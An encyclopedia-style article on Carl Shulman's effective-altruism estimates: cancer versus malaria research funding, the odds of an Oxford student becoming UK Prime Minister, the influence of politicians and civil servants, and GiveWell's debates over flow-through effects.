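# Carl Shulman's estimates of cost-effectiveness, flow-through effects and career odds

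## The blog, its author and its way of estimating

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who has written many short quantitative essays on how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Between 2012 and 2018 he estimated, among other things, how likely a student is to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, how charities compare once their long-run effects are included, and how much a life saved thousands of years ago has changed the world. The Prime Minister estimate appeared on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and most of the others appeared on Shulman's blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*.

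The essays belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for the most effective ways to help others. A few organisations come up in them repeatedly. 80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of hours in a working life, advises people who want to do good through their careers. GiveWell investigates charities and recommends the few that it thinks do the most good per dollar. Its picks in those years included the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to very poor households.

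### The author and the posts

Shulman was born around 1982, has a philosophy degree from Harvard and attended New York University School of Law, according to *Carl Shulman*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's own wiki. He worked at a law firm, Reed Smith, and at a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI reported that he left at the end of August 2013 to study computer science. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that closed in 2024, and an adviser to the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours describes him as its "Director of Careers Research in early 2012" and has six posts under his name, including the Prime Minister post.

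He has since gone back to finance. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner had brought Shulman in as director of research at Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that invests on the expectation of rapid progress in AI. A regulatory filing dated 30 March 2026, examined in *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), shows that he still held the post and owned between a quarter and a half of the management firm. The fund sold most of its public shareholdings in a liquidity crisis that summer, but Hedgeweek reported in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* that it still managed more than $10 billion in November 2026.

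Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (2020) lists 45 posts on the blog, from 24 March 2012 to 30 November 2019, which is also the date of the newest post on the archived front page. Seventeen of them came out in 2014, eight in January. They run from about 300 words to about 5,000, on subjects as varied as nuclear winter, open borders, the brain mass of farm animals and the returns on colonising other stars. From the middle of 2013, most posts open with a paragraph marked "Summary" that gives the conclusion, and often the main number, before the working. Many posts are labelled "EA research notes" and are working papers, sometimes just a table and a few paragraphs of comment. Shulman said he also had a folder of several hundred unpublished drafts.

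### The vocabulary of the estimates

Nearly every post relies on a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that splits an unknown quantity into factors that one can guess or look up. One of the simplest is Shulman's January 2014 estimate for the UK's aid ministry. The ministry's budget divided by its staff comes to more than $6.5 million per employee. If, for illustration, one good employee made that money one per cent more useful, the gain would equal a donation of about $65,000 to programmes of the same quality, which is more than most people could give out of a salary. Anyone can look up the budget and the headcount, but the one per cent is a guess, and the estimated gain changes in proportion to it.

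A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole group, before one knows anything about the individual. The Prime Minister estimate starts from a base rate. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, in the charity lotteries Shulman proposes, a donor swaps $1,000 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. The expected donation is still $1,000, but the expected good rises if large gifts do more good per dollar, for instance because it is worth spending weeks deciding where to give $100,000.

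Cost-effectiveness is the good achieved per unit of money or effort. In health, good is usually measured in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) prevented. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with years of illness weighted by severity. In GiveWell's *Returns to life sciences funding* (2014), the organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated that bed nets cost about $80 per DALY prevented. That figure leaves out flow-through effects, the indirect and long-run consequences of helping people, such as effects on growth, population and technology. A child who survives malaria may grow up to work, raise a family and add to what later generations know. Shulman and Karnofsky argued over how to measure such effects in 2013, and in 2018 Shulman wrote posts trying to estimate them across ten thousand years.

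### Cancer and malaria

One of the shortest posts shows the method and its limits well. In an article of 15 January 2014, Karnofsky very roughly estimated that cancer research costs about $2,800 per life-year gained (one year lived by one person). He credited publicly funded research with half of the future fall in the cancer burden, and counted only deaths, only American patients and only the budget of the US National Cancer Institute.

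Shulman pointed out in the comments the same day that the United States accounts for only about one in 13 of the world's cancer deaths, and that new drugs spread abroad. He added that worldwide research funding, about $19 billion in 2009, was far larger than the American public share. Counting the whole world could multiply the benefit by 13, but it would also multiply the cost by about four, since the National Cancer Institute spends roughly $5 billion a year. If foreign patients gained as much as American ones, this wider scope alone would cut the cost of a life-year from $2,800 to less than $900.

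Shulman published *Cancer vs malaria* (2014) two days later. He was surprised that GiveWell had picked cancer over a disease of the global poor, and returned to some old notes on how the world funds each. The shares of disease burden are for 2010 and the spending figures are for 2009. The last column gives each spending ratio divided by the ratio of burdens.

| | Cancer | Malaria | Cancer ÷ malaria | Per unit of burden |
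|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's DALYs | 7.6% | 3.33% | 2.28 | |
| Research spending | $19 billion | $612 million | 31 | 13.6 |
| Treatment spending | $217 billion | $1.6 billion | 136 | 59 |

Cancer causes somewhat more than twice the burden of malaria, but gets almost 14 times the research money and almost 60 times the treatment money per DALY. Given that the world lost about 2.5 billion DALYs in 2010, this works out to around $100 of research and $1,140 of treatment for each DALY lost to cancer, compared with $7 and $19 for malaria.

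This matters to a donor because of diminishing returns. Funders who choose sensibly pay for the most promising projects first, so each further million goes to something a little less promising. A field with $7 of funding per DALY may still have good unfunded projects of a kind that a field with $100 per DALY paid for long ago.

The mix of spending also differs, with research spending equal to 38% of treatment spending for malaria but only 9% for cancer. Shulman argues that patients in rich countries have good reason to pay for their own treatment but little reason to pay for research that will benefit everyone later. Donors fund most malaria research and treatment, and can choose the mix they think helps most. He noted that the Gates Foundation, which tries to compare costs and results, had put much of its malaria money into research, and thought this should give pause to people who donate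 for bed nets. He also suggested that rich countries would serve their own citizens better by moving some health spending from treatment to research.

The ratios measure spending, and Shulman also wanted evidence of results. He cited a promising malaria vaccine, RTS,S, and a cheaper way of making the antimalarial drug artemisinin. He contrasted these with cancer research, which had a far larger budget but, with a few exceptions, had at best modestly lengthened survival. Karnofsky objected that RTS,S seemed to be only 25–50% effective and that artemisinin already cost a dollar or two a dose, perhaps less. Shulman answered that going from no vaccine to a poor one was still striking progress, and that nothing comparable existed for cancer. Karnofsky replied that cancer researchers also had plenty of striking laboratory results, and that neither field had produced much lately if judged by people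 actually helped. He still guessed that malaria research was the better investment.

Karnofsky had the stronger argument, because a few successes picked out after the event cannot show how much a field yields per dollar. Later events have not settled the matter. The World Health Organization recommended RTS,S in 2021 and a second malaria vaccine in 2023, while immunotherapy has lengthened survival in several cancers. Shulman also added a rival explanation to the post, which he credited to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Gates Foundation may be better than government science agencies at choosing projects. If so, malaria's record reflects the skill of one funder, and an extra dollar from another funder might not achieve as much.

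Estimating the value of the next dollar from the table requires an assumption about how returns change as budgets grow. If each doubling of a research budget removes the same fraction of the burden for either disease, the value of one more dollar is proportional to burden divided by budget, and a dollar for malaria research is worth 13.6 times as much as a dollar for cancer research. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of the budget, so that four times the money achieves twice as much, malaria's advantage shrinks to about 2.4. Malaria might also be harder to reduce through research. Karnofsky thought that future progress against it would depend more on aid and delivery than on new technology. If research money removed only a tenth as large a fraction of the malaria burden as of the cancer burden, 13.6 would become 1.4, and under the square-root assumption cancer research would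 come out ahead by four to one.

A reader of the post raised a different difficulty, that today's DALY burden figures may understate what a cure for cancer would eventually be worth, because research pays off years later and a person who escapes malaria will probably live long enough to be at risk of cancer.

Even a good estimate of results per dollar is not enough if it is an average. Suppose the first $10 million of a programme saves 10,000 life-years and the next $90 million saves 9,000. The average cost is about $5,300 per life-year, but the later ones cost $10,000 each, and a new donor will probably pay more than that. Karnofsky said that his $2,800 figure applied only to the average dollar. The same problem arose years later with a study that credited US federal cancer funding with saving one DALY per $326. The forum post *Claim that US cancer research is comparable to...* shared the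 figure because it seemed to put cancer research close to the best charities in Africa in cost-effectiveness. The post quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected that this too was an average and did not show what extra money would achieve.

Lopsided funding is easier to show, and showing it does not require comparing rich countries with poor ones. According to *Medical research: cancer is hugely overfunded*, a later analysis mainly about the UK, cancer gets 43% of research spending but accounts for 9% of the disease burden. That is between seven and eight times as much spending per unit of burden as for all other diseases together.

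### How errors combine

A Fermi estimate multiplies several factors together, so their errors multiply too. For example, if a health programme reaches 1,000 people, prevents 0.1 deaths per person and gains 30 life-years per death prevented, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.1 × 30 = 3,000 life-years. If the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double the guess, the true total could be up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times smaller or larger than the estimate. That is a 64-fold range, from 375 to 24,000 life-years.

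Extreme results are rare when the errors are independent, because some of the errors cancel. Suppose each of the three factors is equally likely to be double or half the guess. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one gives 24,000 life-years, three give 6,000, three give 1,500 and one gives 375. The result is therefore within a factor of two of the original estimate three times in four. In general, the squares of independent errors add on a logarithmic scale, so three errors of a factor of two make a typical combined error of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3, well short of the maximum of 8.

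The average of those eight outcomes is about 5,900 life-years, nearly twice the estimate from multiplying the best guesses, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. Someone who cares about expected value therefore cannot just multiply best guesses together, and much of the expected value may come from one unlikely, very good outcome.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. An analyst who is fond of a programme may skew every factor in the same direction, so that the errors compound towards 8 instead of cancelling. Problems of this kind are part of why GiveWell came to put less weight on such calculations, which it described in *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* (2016) as generally extremely rough and sometimes badly flawed.

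Rough estimates matter less when the question is only which of two numbers is larger. The ratio of 13.6 for research spending comes from four inputs, two burdens and two budgets. If each were wrong by a factor of 1.5, all in the direction that inflates the ratio, the true ratio would still be about 2.7. Each would have to be wrong by nearly a factor of two in that direction for the true ratio to fall to one. Shulman's claim that cancer gets more research money per unit of burden is therefore fairly safe. The claim that another dollar would do more against malaria also depends on the fraction of each disease that extra research would remove, and an estimate of that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

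## The odds of becoming Prime Minister, 2012 to 2014

In early 2012 some members of 80,000 Hours thought they might do well in politics and wanted to compare it with research or starting a company. For that, they needed to know how much power politicians have, how much good different policies do, and how likely a given person is to reach office. Shulman addressed only the last question, in *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*, which 80,000 Hours posted on 17 February 2012. He concluded that the right kind of student might have as much as a 1 in 3 chance of becoming a Member of Parliament (MP) and a 1 in 300 chance of becoming Prime Minister.

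### From the whole population to one Oxford course

Shulman's calculation starts with the odds for everyone in the country and then narrows the group. The UK had about 62.26 million people in mid-2010 and 650 MPs, so a randomly chosen person had a 1 in 96,000 chance of being an MP then. The chance of being one at some point in life is higher, because most MPs serve for only part of their lives. A parliamentary study had found 906 living former MPs, and Shulman expected even more people then alive to become MPs later. He estimated that at least 3,100 living people were past, present or future MPs, which gives odds of 1 in 20,000.

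He gave the inputs and the result for Oxford graduates, and the calculation appears to be as follows. About 750,000 children were born in the UK each year around the time the students of 2010 were born. At odds of 1 in 20,000, about 37 of each year's children will become MPs. Oxford graduates held 102 of the 650 seats (16%) after the 2010 election, so about six of the 37 will have been to Oxford. The university awarded 3,092 undergraduate degrees in 2010, which puts a graduate's odds of becoming an MP at about six in 3,092, or 1 in 500.

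Oxford's course in Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE) attracts many would-be politicians. Its 239 students a year made up just under 8% of Oxford's graduates, but 35 of the 102 MPs who went to Oxford had taken it. A PPE graduate was therefore about four times as likely to become an MP as the average Oxford graduate, with odds of 1 in 125. Excluding foreign students, who made up 14% of the total, improves the odds to 1 in 108.

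Many PPE graduates never try for Parliament. Shulman guessed that looking only at those focused on elected office might improve the odds by a factor of 3 or 10, to between 1 in 36 and 1 in 11. To get a better estimate, he looked for students who had already won an election.

### The 22 presidents

Shulman chose the presidents of the Oxford Union, a debating society, and of the Oxford University Student Union, the student government. People with Oxford connections had told him that the Oxford Union tended to supply politicians to the right and the Student Union to the left. Student politics does seem to lead to Parliament. Thomson and Richards (1996) reported in *Breeding ground for governors* that a fifth of the 130 new MPs of 1992 had held office in student politics. But Shulman needed the share of student politicians who become MPs, which this figure doesn't give.

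Shulman searched Google for 11 presidents each of the student union and the Oxford Union, starting in 1974 and skipping three foreigners on the Oxford Union's list. He counted ten of the 22 as having pursued politics. Four of these became MPs: John Grogan and Matthew Taylor from the student union, and Colin Moynihan and Damian Green from the Oxford Union. Two stood for Parliament and lost. Of the other four, one headed a London borough council, one headed a county council, one worked as a political private secretary to Edward Heath, and one sat in the House of Lords by inheritance. Eight more presidents seem to have gone into law, business, journalism and similar fields, and Shulman could find nothing about the remaining four.

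He assumed that half of the untraced four had tried for office and failed. That means four of the 12 who tried succeeded, or 1 in 3. He then gave an MP of this kind "as much as" a 1 in 100 chance of becoming Prime Minister, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 300. For a president still at Oxford, he gave odds of 1 in 300 to 1 in 500.

Shulman did not show how he got the 1 in 100, but it can be reconstructed from other figures in the post. He estimated that a Prime Minister stays in office for a third to a half as long as an MP stays in the Commons. The country therefore has two or three Prime Ministers in the time it takes to replace all 650 MPs once, which gives an average MP a chance of between 1 in 325 and 1 in 217. He also forecast that between one and two thirds of Prime Ministers over the next few decades would come from Oxford or Cambridge, whose graduates held about a quarter of the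 seats. That makes an MP from either university 1.35 to 2.7 times as likely as the average MP to become Prime Minister. Combining the two ranges gives odds between 1 in 240 and 1 in 80. The 1 in 100 is towards the favourable end of this range, perhaps because Shulman added something for having been a president.

### How much the sample can bear

With only twelve people, the 95% confidence interval for 4 in 12 is wide, from about 10% to 65%. Even if the 1 in 100 were exactly right, the odds of becoming Prime Minister could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 150. The 1 in 100 is also uncertain, and errors in the two factors multiply.

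The interval also assumes that the right 12 people are in the group. The table shows how the estimate changes under other ways of deciding who tried.

| Who counts as having tried | MPs in the group | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The ten, plus half of the untraced (Shulman's choice) | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| The ten only | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The ten, plus all of the untraced | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Only those known to have stood for the Commons | 4 of 6 | 67% |
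| All 22 presidents | 4 of 22 | 18% |

The estimate depends more on what counts as having "pursued politics" than on the untraced presidents. As far as Shulman's descriptions show, four of the ten never stood for the Commons. Dropping them doubles the estimate, but that is surely too generous, because many people who want a seat never get onto the ballot. Someone who hoped for one at 21, worked for a party for two years and then joined a bank would look much like a lifelong banker in a Google search. The 18% figure doesn't require guessing at anyone's intentions, though it probably understates the chances of a president who is determined to win a seat.

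Shulman also wrote that two of the Union presidents had reached the Cabinet. He listed their jobs as Minister of Sport (Moynihan) and Minister of Immigration (Green), which are both junior posts outside the Cabinet. Green joined the Cabinet in 2016, but neither man had done so when Shulman was writing. The mistake does not directly affect the calculation, but it makes the MPs in the sample look more senior than they were.

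A more serious problem is that Shulman's opening paragraphs offered these odds to people with "a strong academic background, interest in politics, and social skill", a description that fits far more students than ever win a presidency. He did say further down that a keen student with less proven political skill should expect worse odds. Multiplying his odds of 1 in 36 to 1 in 11 for a PPE graduate focused on elected office by the same 1 in 100 suggests that such a student's odds of becoming Prime Minister are between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 1,100.

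Odds of 1 in 300 look reasonable for actual presidents. The Oxford Union elects a new president every term and the student union elected one a year, so together they had about four a year. If each had a 1 in 300 chance, one of these presidents would become Prime Minister roughly every 75 years. Boris Johnson, a former Union president, became Prime Minister in 2019. One case cannot confirm a rate this low, but it gives no reason to think that Shulman was too optimistic about this group.

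### The Prime Ministers since 2012

Shulman's forecast about Oxford and Cambridge is easier to check. Nine of the 13 Prime Ministers from 1940 to 2012 had been to Oxford, and he expected regression to the mean to lower that share, but so far it has not. David Cameron, who was in office when the post appeared, took his first degree at Oxford, as did four of his six successors: Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak. Keir Starmer took his first degree at Leeds and a postgraduate law degree at Oxford. Andy Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, is the first Cambridge graduate to be Prime Minister since Stanley Baldwin in 1937 (Newcastle University, 2026).

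All seven therefore studied at one of the two universities, and five of the six newcomers took their first degree there. At least five out of six would do so about 35% of the time if the true share were two thirds (the top of Shulman's range), but about 2% of the time if it were one third. The result is consistent with the upper part of his range, while the lower part looks doubtful.

Turnover has also risen. Burnham was the seventh Prime Minister in ten years, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *UK*. Since February 2012, the country has had a new one about every two and a half years, compared with about every five years between 1901 and 2012. If MPs stay in the Commons as long as they used to, each MP's chance of becoming Prime Minister has roughly doubled, from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 150. This is less of an improvement for an altruist than it sounds, because tenure has halved and the expected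 number of years in office is therefore the same. A Prime Minister who lasts two years may well achieve less than half of what one who lasts five can.

### When a long shot is worth taking

A 1 in 300 chance would put off most people who want the job for its own sake. Shulman argued that altruists have a special reason to take such risks when success brings something they can keep using for important goods without severe diminishing returns.

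He doubted that the highest offices meet this condition. He thought a Prime Minister could run out of good ways to use political influence, just as a charity can run out of room for more funding. The risk is greatest for someone who thinks the most important causes are small. Suppose a Prime Minister could steer £3 billion to such a cause. A 1 in 300 chance of doing so is worth £10 million in expectation. But if the cause can only use £300 million well, the chance is worth little more than £1 million. Shulman wrote that anyone recommending politics would have to explain how to apply the influence and how far the opportunities scale. He left both questions for later.

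### What others made of the odds

80,000 Hours presented the figures to Oxford's PPE society, and the student newspaper Cherwell reported the talk under the headline *Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP*. The headline left out the condition that they pursue politics, but the article included it. The article also gave odds of up to 1 in 12 for a PPE student who wants to be an MP, which is close to Shulman's 1 in 125 multiplied by his factor of ten. Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours told the paper that the research showed a correlation and did not establish whether studying PPE, rather than law or physics, gives anyone an advantage. The society's president, Evan Lum, pointed out that the 1 in 3 applied only to Union presidents and that the average PPE student's chance was around 1 in 100.

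Prospect's *How the Oxford Union lost its way* (2013) left out the condition altogether, crediting 80,000 Hours with the claim that Union presidents have a one in three chance of becoming an MP. Only two of the 11 Union presidents in the sample became MPs.

In February 2014, 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* addressed how much influence those odds are worth, a question Shulman had left open. It considers a capable PPE graduate who sets out to become a politician, and multiplies that person's share of political influence by the share of public spending that politicians control, and then by the budget.

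| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | 5% of MPs, 20–25% of the Cabinet and shadow cabinet |
| One such graduate's share of that | 1/50 | About 200 UK students a year, of whom a fifth to a third are committed to politics |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Three successive halvings, for officials and outside bodies, for voters, and for other party players |
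| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| Annual public spending | £720 billion | 2013 budget |
| **Product** | **£150 million** | |
| Discount for unusual aims and the difficulty of coordinating | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for slow and indirect effects | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |
| **Result** | **£7.5–75 million** | |

The result is for a whole career, even though the budget is for one year. Each year brings one new class of PPE students and one new budget, so long-run spending per student equals one year's budget divided among one year's class. 80,000 Hours judged £7.5–75 million competitive with what the same person could donate from a career in finance, before counting a politician's power over laws. The low end is for someone with a very specific aim, such as funding one organisation, and the high end is for broad aims such as evidence-based policy.

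The estimate depends heavily on the choice of PPE graduates. 80,000 Hours repeated the calculation for a random Oxford or Cambridge graduate and got roughly £94,000 to £940,000. It then multiplied this by a guessed factor of ten for someone who intends to go into politics, which gave £1–10 million.

PPE's share of influence is also likely to regress to the mean. PPE was picked because it stands out from every other course in the country, so its past share was probably due in part to luck and is likely to be lower in future. 80,000 Hours said that it allowed for this by using 15% instead of 25%. But 15% is the result of giving MPs and ministers equal weight, and rounding it to 1/6 raised it. A real correction would have gone below 15%. If the share fell to the 5% that PPE graduates have among MPs, the result would be about £2.3–23 million.

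The model also credits each politician with a full share of influence. If this graduate stayed out, someone else, quite possibly another PPE graduate, would take the seat and use the influence too. The graduate therefore adds only the difference between the two people's priorities. 80,000 Hours discussed a related deduction, for the good that the diverted money would have done anyway, but left it out of the headline figure. It described its estimates as conservative throughout, which is hard to reconcile with its expectation that they would fall with further research. It put the error at a factor of ten or more.

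80,000 Hours' *Party politics*, a career profile published in August 2014, was still on the organisation's site in March 2026. It recommends a career in party politics mainly to Oxford and Cambridge graduates and people who have done well in student politics, and links to "our analysis" for the odds. It warns that most people who try will fail and may find that their experience counts for little outside politics and policy, so it suggests a small test first, such as student politics or an internship with an MP. UK politics is no longer prominent in the organisation's advice, though. In August 2026 the site's menu listed careers in AI first and included US electoral politics among its other top paths, but had no British equivalent.

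### Influence without winning an election

Some unelected government employees also direct large sums. In a post of 16 January 2014 on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman estimated that the UK's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DfID), spent $6.5 million per employee. He divided £6.7 billion of current spending in 2011–12 by 1,565 permanent staff, a headcount from March 2010, to get £4.3 million each. Adding the £1.4 billion capital budget would raise the average to £5.2 million. DfID already paid for vaccines, malaria nets and other highly effective programmes, so he expected its staff to have chances to expand them.

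The average is a poor guide to any one person's influence, and Shulman wrote that he was very uncertain how much influence a staff member could have. Many of the 1,565 staff had junior or narrow jobs, and the rest worked under mandates from above. Bowerman commented that the Secretary of State, a political appointee, decides on many programmes. He suggested looking instead at the Fast Stream, the civil service's accelerated graduate scheme. If its entrants control 10% of the budget, which was a guess, dividing that share by the number who join DfID each year gives the amount that each will control over a career there. With 20 entrants a year, for example, each would control about £40 million.

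*Policy-oriented government jobs*, a later career guide from 80,000 Hours, divides DfID's budget by the number of staff, which gives £4 million per employee, or £111 million for each of about 90 senior civil servants. Both figures count the same money, so if the senior staff really direct £111 million each, nothing is left for the others. 80,000 Hours guessed that a talented official could improve spending by 1–10%. It had interviewed a Treasury official who decided how £250 million was spent, because ministers were looking only at larger sums, but many other civil servants said they did not feel they had much influence. Ministers can also overrule a whole department, as they did in 2020 when they merged DfID into the Foreign Office.

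## GiveWell and the measurement of indirect effects, 2013 and 2014

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "flow-through effects" in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), a blog post of 15 May that uses the phrase only in its title. When a reader asked about the term the following January, he explained that the good a donor does "flows through" from the people helped directly to others. He admitted that the term wasn't ideal, but thought "indirect consequences" sounded more like harm than benefit. Later writers have also used "ripple effects" and "knock-on effects", according to *Indirect long-term effects*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

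The idea behind the term was that economic development and "general human empowerment" do far more good than harm, often in ways nobody expects. Karnofsky had listed this among GiveWell's basic beliefs in April, in *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics*, and in May he gave his reasons. Life has improved in almost every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution, and rich countries do better than poor ones on almost every measure he could think of. Fears about new technology have mostly not come true. US emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century but have since fallen a long way. He accepted that development had brought catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, but thought that, given where the world now stood, faster development looked safer than slower.

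He thought indirect benefits arise because people who become richer, healthier and better informed can take on problems they would otherwise have ignored. His example was GiveWell, whose founders could start it only because earlier progress had given them money, education and technology. If children saved by bed nets later take on such problems, the indirect benefits of a donation could exceed the direct ones, and conceivably even a donor who cares only about women's education would do best to buy bed nets.

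Nick Beckstead, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected in the comments. He argued that if solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, its indirect effects should also be about ten times as large, so the bigger problem would still rank higher. Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor can have either a 10% chance of solving a problem and saving 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving another and saving a million. Counting only direct effects, the second option is ten times better, with 1,000 expected lives saved against 100. But suppose each survivor has a 1% chance of going to work on the problem that remains, with the same odds of success as the donor. Karnofsky concluded that the first option then becomes about ten times better.

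That was a slip. A thousand survivors would include ten who work on the larger problem, with a combined 1% chance of solving it, which is worth 10,000 expected lives. Adding the survivors themselves gives 11,000, but the donor has only a 10% chance of solving the first problem and saving them. The expected total is therefore 1,100 lives, against about 1,000 for the second problem. In this example, indirect effects are just large enough to reverse a tenfold gap. Beckstead himself objected that the example fits only cases where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world, and Karnofsky agreed.

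The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a correlation between wealth and good lives does not show which causes which. Even if wealth is the cause, showing that the indirect effects of growth are good does not show that they are large. Each extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, so it might take an enormous amount of untargeted growth to improve welfare much. Karnofsky answered that he had only meant to show that the comparison was less clear than it looked. He still thought a dollar given to an effective health charity did more good than a dollar added to a poor country's output.

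### Survivors who emigrate

Shulman described a specific indirect effect in *How immigration could make AMF more cost-effective*, a blog post of 8 July 2013. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) saved a child's life for just under $2,300. Most of these children will grow up to be very poor, so they seem likely to add little to the world's economy. Shulman thought economic activity might do more for technology, institutions and peace than healthy years of life do, which would make AMF less impressive when judged by its long-run effects.

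Some of the survivors may emigrate, though. Shulman cited a study that compared immigrants in the United States with workers in their home countries who had similar education and other visible characteristics. Nigerians earned 14.85 times as much in the United States, Ghanaians 7.12 times and Ethiopians 4.35 times. If one survivor in 14 moved from Nigeria and earned the American wage, the average earnings of all survivors would double. Doubling the average would take about one in six from Ghana and three in ten from Ethiopia.

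Far fewer than that can move now, because rich countries mostly turn away poor migrants with little schooling. Shulman compared the average income of people born in a country, wherever they now live, with the average income of its residents. In most poor African countries the first was less than 20% higher, although it was 30% higher for Sierra Leone and 52% higher for Liberia. He argued that the chance of some rich country opening its borders could still raise the expected value. If there is a 10% chance of this, and half of the survivors from Ghana would then leave, expected earnings rise by about 30%.

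Open borders also matter to the argument for a reason Shulman didn't mention. If a rich country admits a fixed number of people each year, a survivor who gets a place probably takes it from someone else. An extra survivor adds an extra migrant only where the number of places doesn't limit migration. The earnings ratios may also be too high for this purpose, because people who emigrate may differ from those who stay in ways the study could not match. Shulman did warn that migrants' wages might fall as more arrived, and that the chance of radical reform might be negligible.

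### The discussion of August 2013

Shulman, Beckstead and Karnofsky debated the subject by phone on 19 August 2013. Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, also joined the call, as did Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. Christiano had written an essay calling for research on the long-run effects of reducing poverty, speeding up growth and improving science. The transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), has no speaker names, but the context often makes clear who is talking.

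One participant suggested that GiveWell had already put a lot of work into estimating how many infant deaths bed nets prevent per dollar, and that further effort would be better spent on studying how lower infant mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years.

Karnofsky agreed that the question was very important, but doubted that GiveWell would learn much from an hour of work on it. His staff had read the economic research on whether lower mortality reduces births or raises growth, and he thought many people had worked on this for a long time without getting far. But they could get a basic picture of an unfamiliar cause in about 20 hours by phoning two or three experts and reading what they sent. He thought it very unlikely that he would drop a promising, uncrowded cause because a rough calculation about the next thousand years favoured a different one.

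The others tested this with factory farming. Healthier people can go on to do useful things, while better-treated chickens cannot, so one could quickly conclude that animal welfare has small long-run effects. Karnofsky accepted the reasoning but not the conclusion. He said much past progress came from people who did something useful unusually well, with results nobody could have predicted. Work on factory farming might have similar effects.

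Shulman concentrated on what to measure. Spending on drug research or better computer chips grows with total output, which is a reason to count dollars. Happiness grows more like the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Peace and good government seem to correlate with income per person. He cited India and Pakistan as countries large enough to afford nuclear weapons but still poor and fairly unstable, which might be a reason to focus on raising incomes in large poor countries. He thought there were at least a dozen plausible measures. Interventions that do spectacularly well on one often do badly on another, which he saw as part of the reason they are not already widely used.

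One practical case was the effect of saving children's lives on birth rates. If parents have fewer children when child deaths fall, saving a child adds less than one person to the population, and some researchers think the population even shrinks. One participant said that outsiders could not tell how GiveWell had handled this when it ranked its charities. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had looked into it but never finished writing it up because the studies were so weak. He conceded that this work would make sense if GiveWell's main aim were to perfect its comparison of its top three charities, but said it could spend another 20 years on that and quite likely not change their order.

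Karnofsky's test was demanding, because research on long-run effects can be useful without eliminating a whole cause, for instance if it persuades donors to move some money from bed nets to cash. GiveWell was also already relying on a long-range judgement, which postponing the research left unexamined. Karnofsky had written in April that GiveWell put more weight on helping humans than on helping animals partly because of its faith in human empowerment.

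His view of how hard the research would be was better supported. Wiblin proposed a public trial in which half a dozen people would work for a couple of years, though he thought it more likely than not that they would produce few concrete recommendations. Karnofsky said he would be glad to see someone else do it. MIRI reported afterwards that all five seemed to think such research would be valuable, and that Wiblin might organise some. Three years later, in *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, Wiblin (2016) still described the effects as very important and very hard to estimate.

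### Candidate measures

On 11 December 2013, Shulman expanded his August remarks into a list of possible proxies for flow-through effects, meaning things that can be measured now and tend to go along with a better long-run future. The table gives the main ones.

| Measure | Why it might track long-run value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | Protection with a fixed cost, such as asteroid defence, takes a smaller share of income | Harmful projects with a fixed cost also become more affordable |
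| Population | More people means more exceptional talent, and more who could gain from development or migration | Extra people may add little to output at first |
| Income per head, or total log income | Richer countries do better on most other measures | The correlation does not show what causes what |
| Schooling and test scores | High scores go with higher incomes, less crime and faster national growth | Years in school can rise without much more learning |
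| Health and lifespan | Longer working lives add capacity, and older populations seem less violent | Older people hold the views of earlier times, which is bad if morality is improving |
| Peace and cooperation | War is a major source of catastrophic risk | The worst wars are rare, so recent death rates are a poor guide |
| Quality of institutions | Existing scores help to predict other good outcomes | Political bias may affect the definitions |
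| Technology | It makes people richer and more capable | It also brings dangerous inventions sooner |

Shulman warned that he did not know how these measures affect each other, and that deliberately raising one may break its correlation with the rest. For example, children tend to learn more in countries where they spend more years in school, but a donor who pays for school buildings may increase years of schooling without increasing learning. Saving lives in a poor country can also break a correlation, because each survivor who earns less than the average lowers income per head even though nobody has become poorer.

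He gave the measures no weights, so a donor cannot use the list alone to decide what to choose. Bed nets do well on population and cash transfers do well on log income, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each measure gets.

A reader called Nick noted that inequality was missing, and another replied that total log income already includes it. For example, an extra $500 doubles the income of someone who earns $500, but raises the income of someone who earns $50,000 by only 1%, which is about a seventieth of a doubling on a log scale. Total output grows by $500 in both cases.

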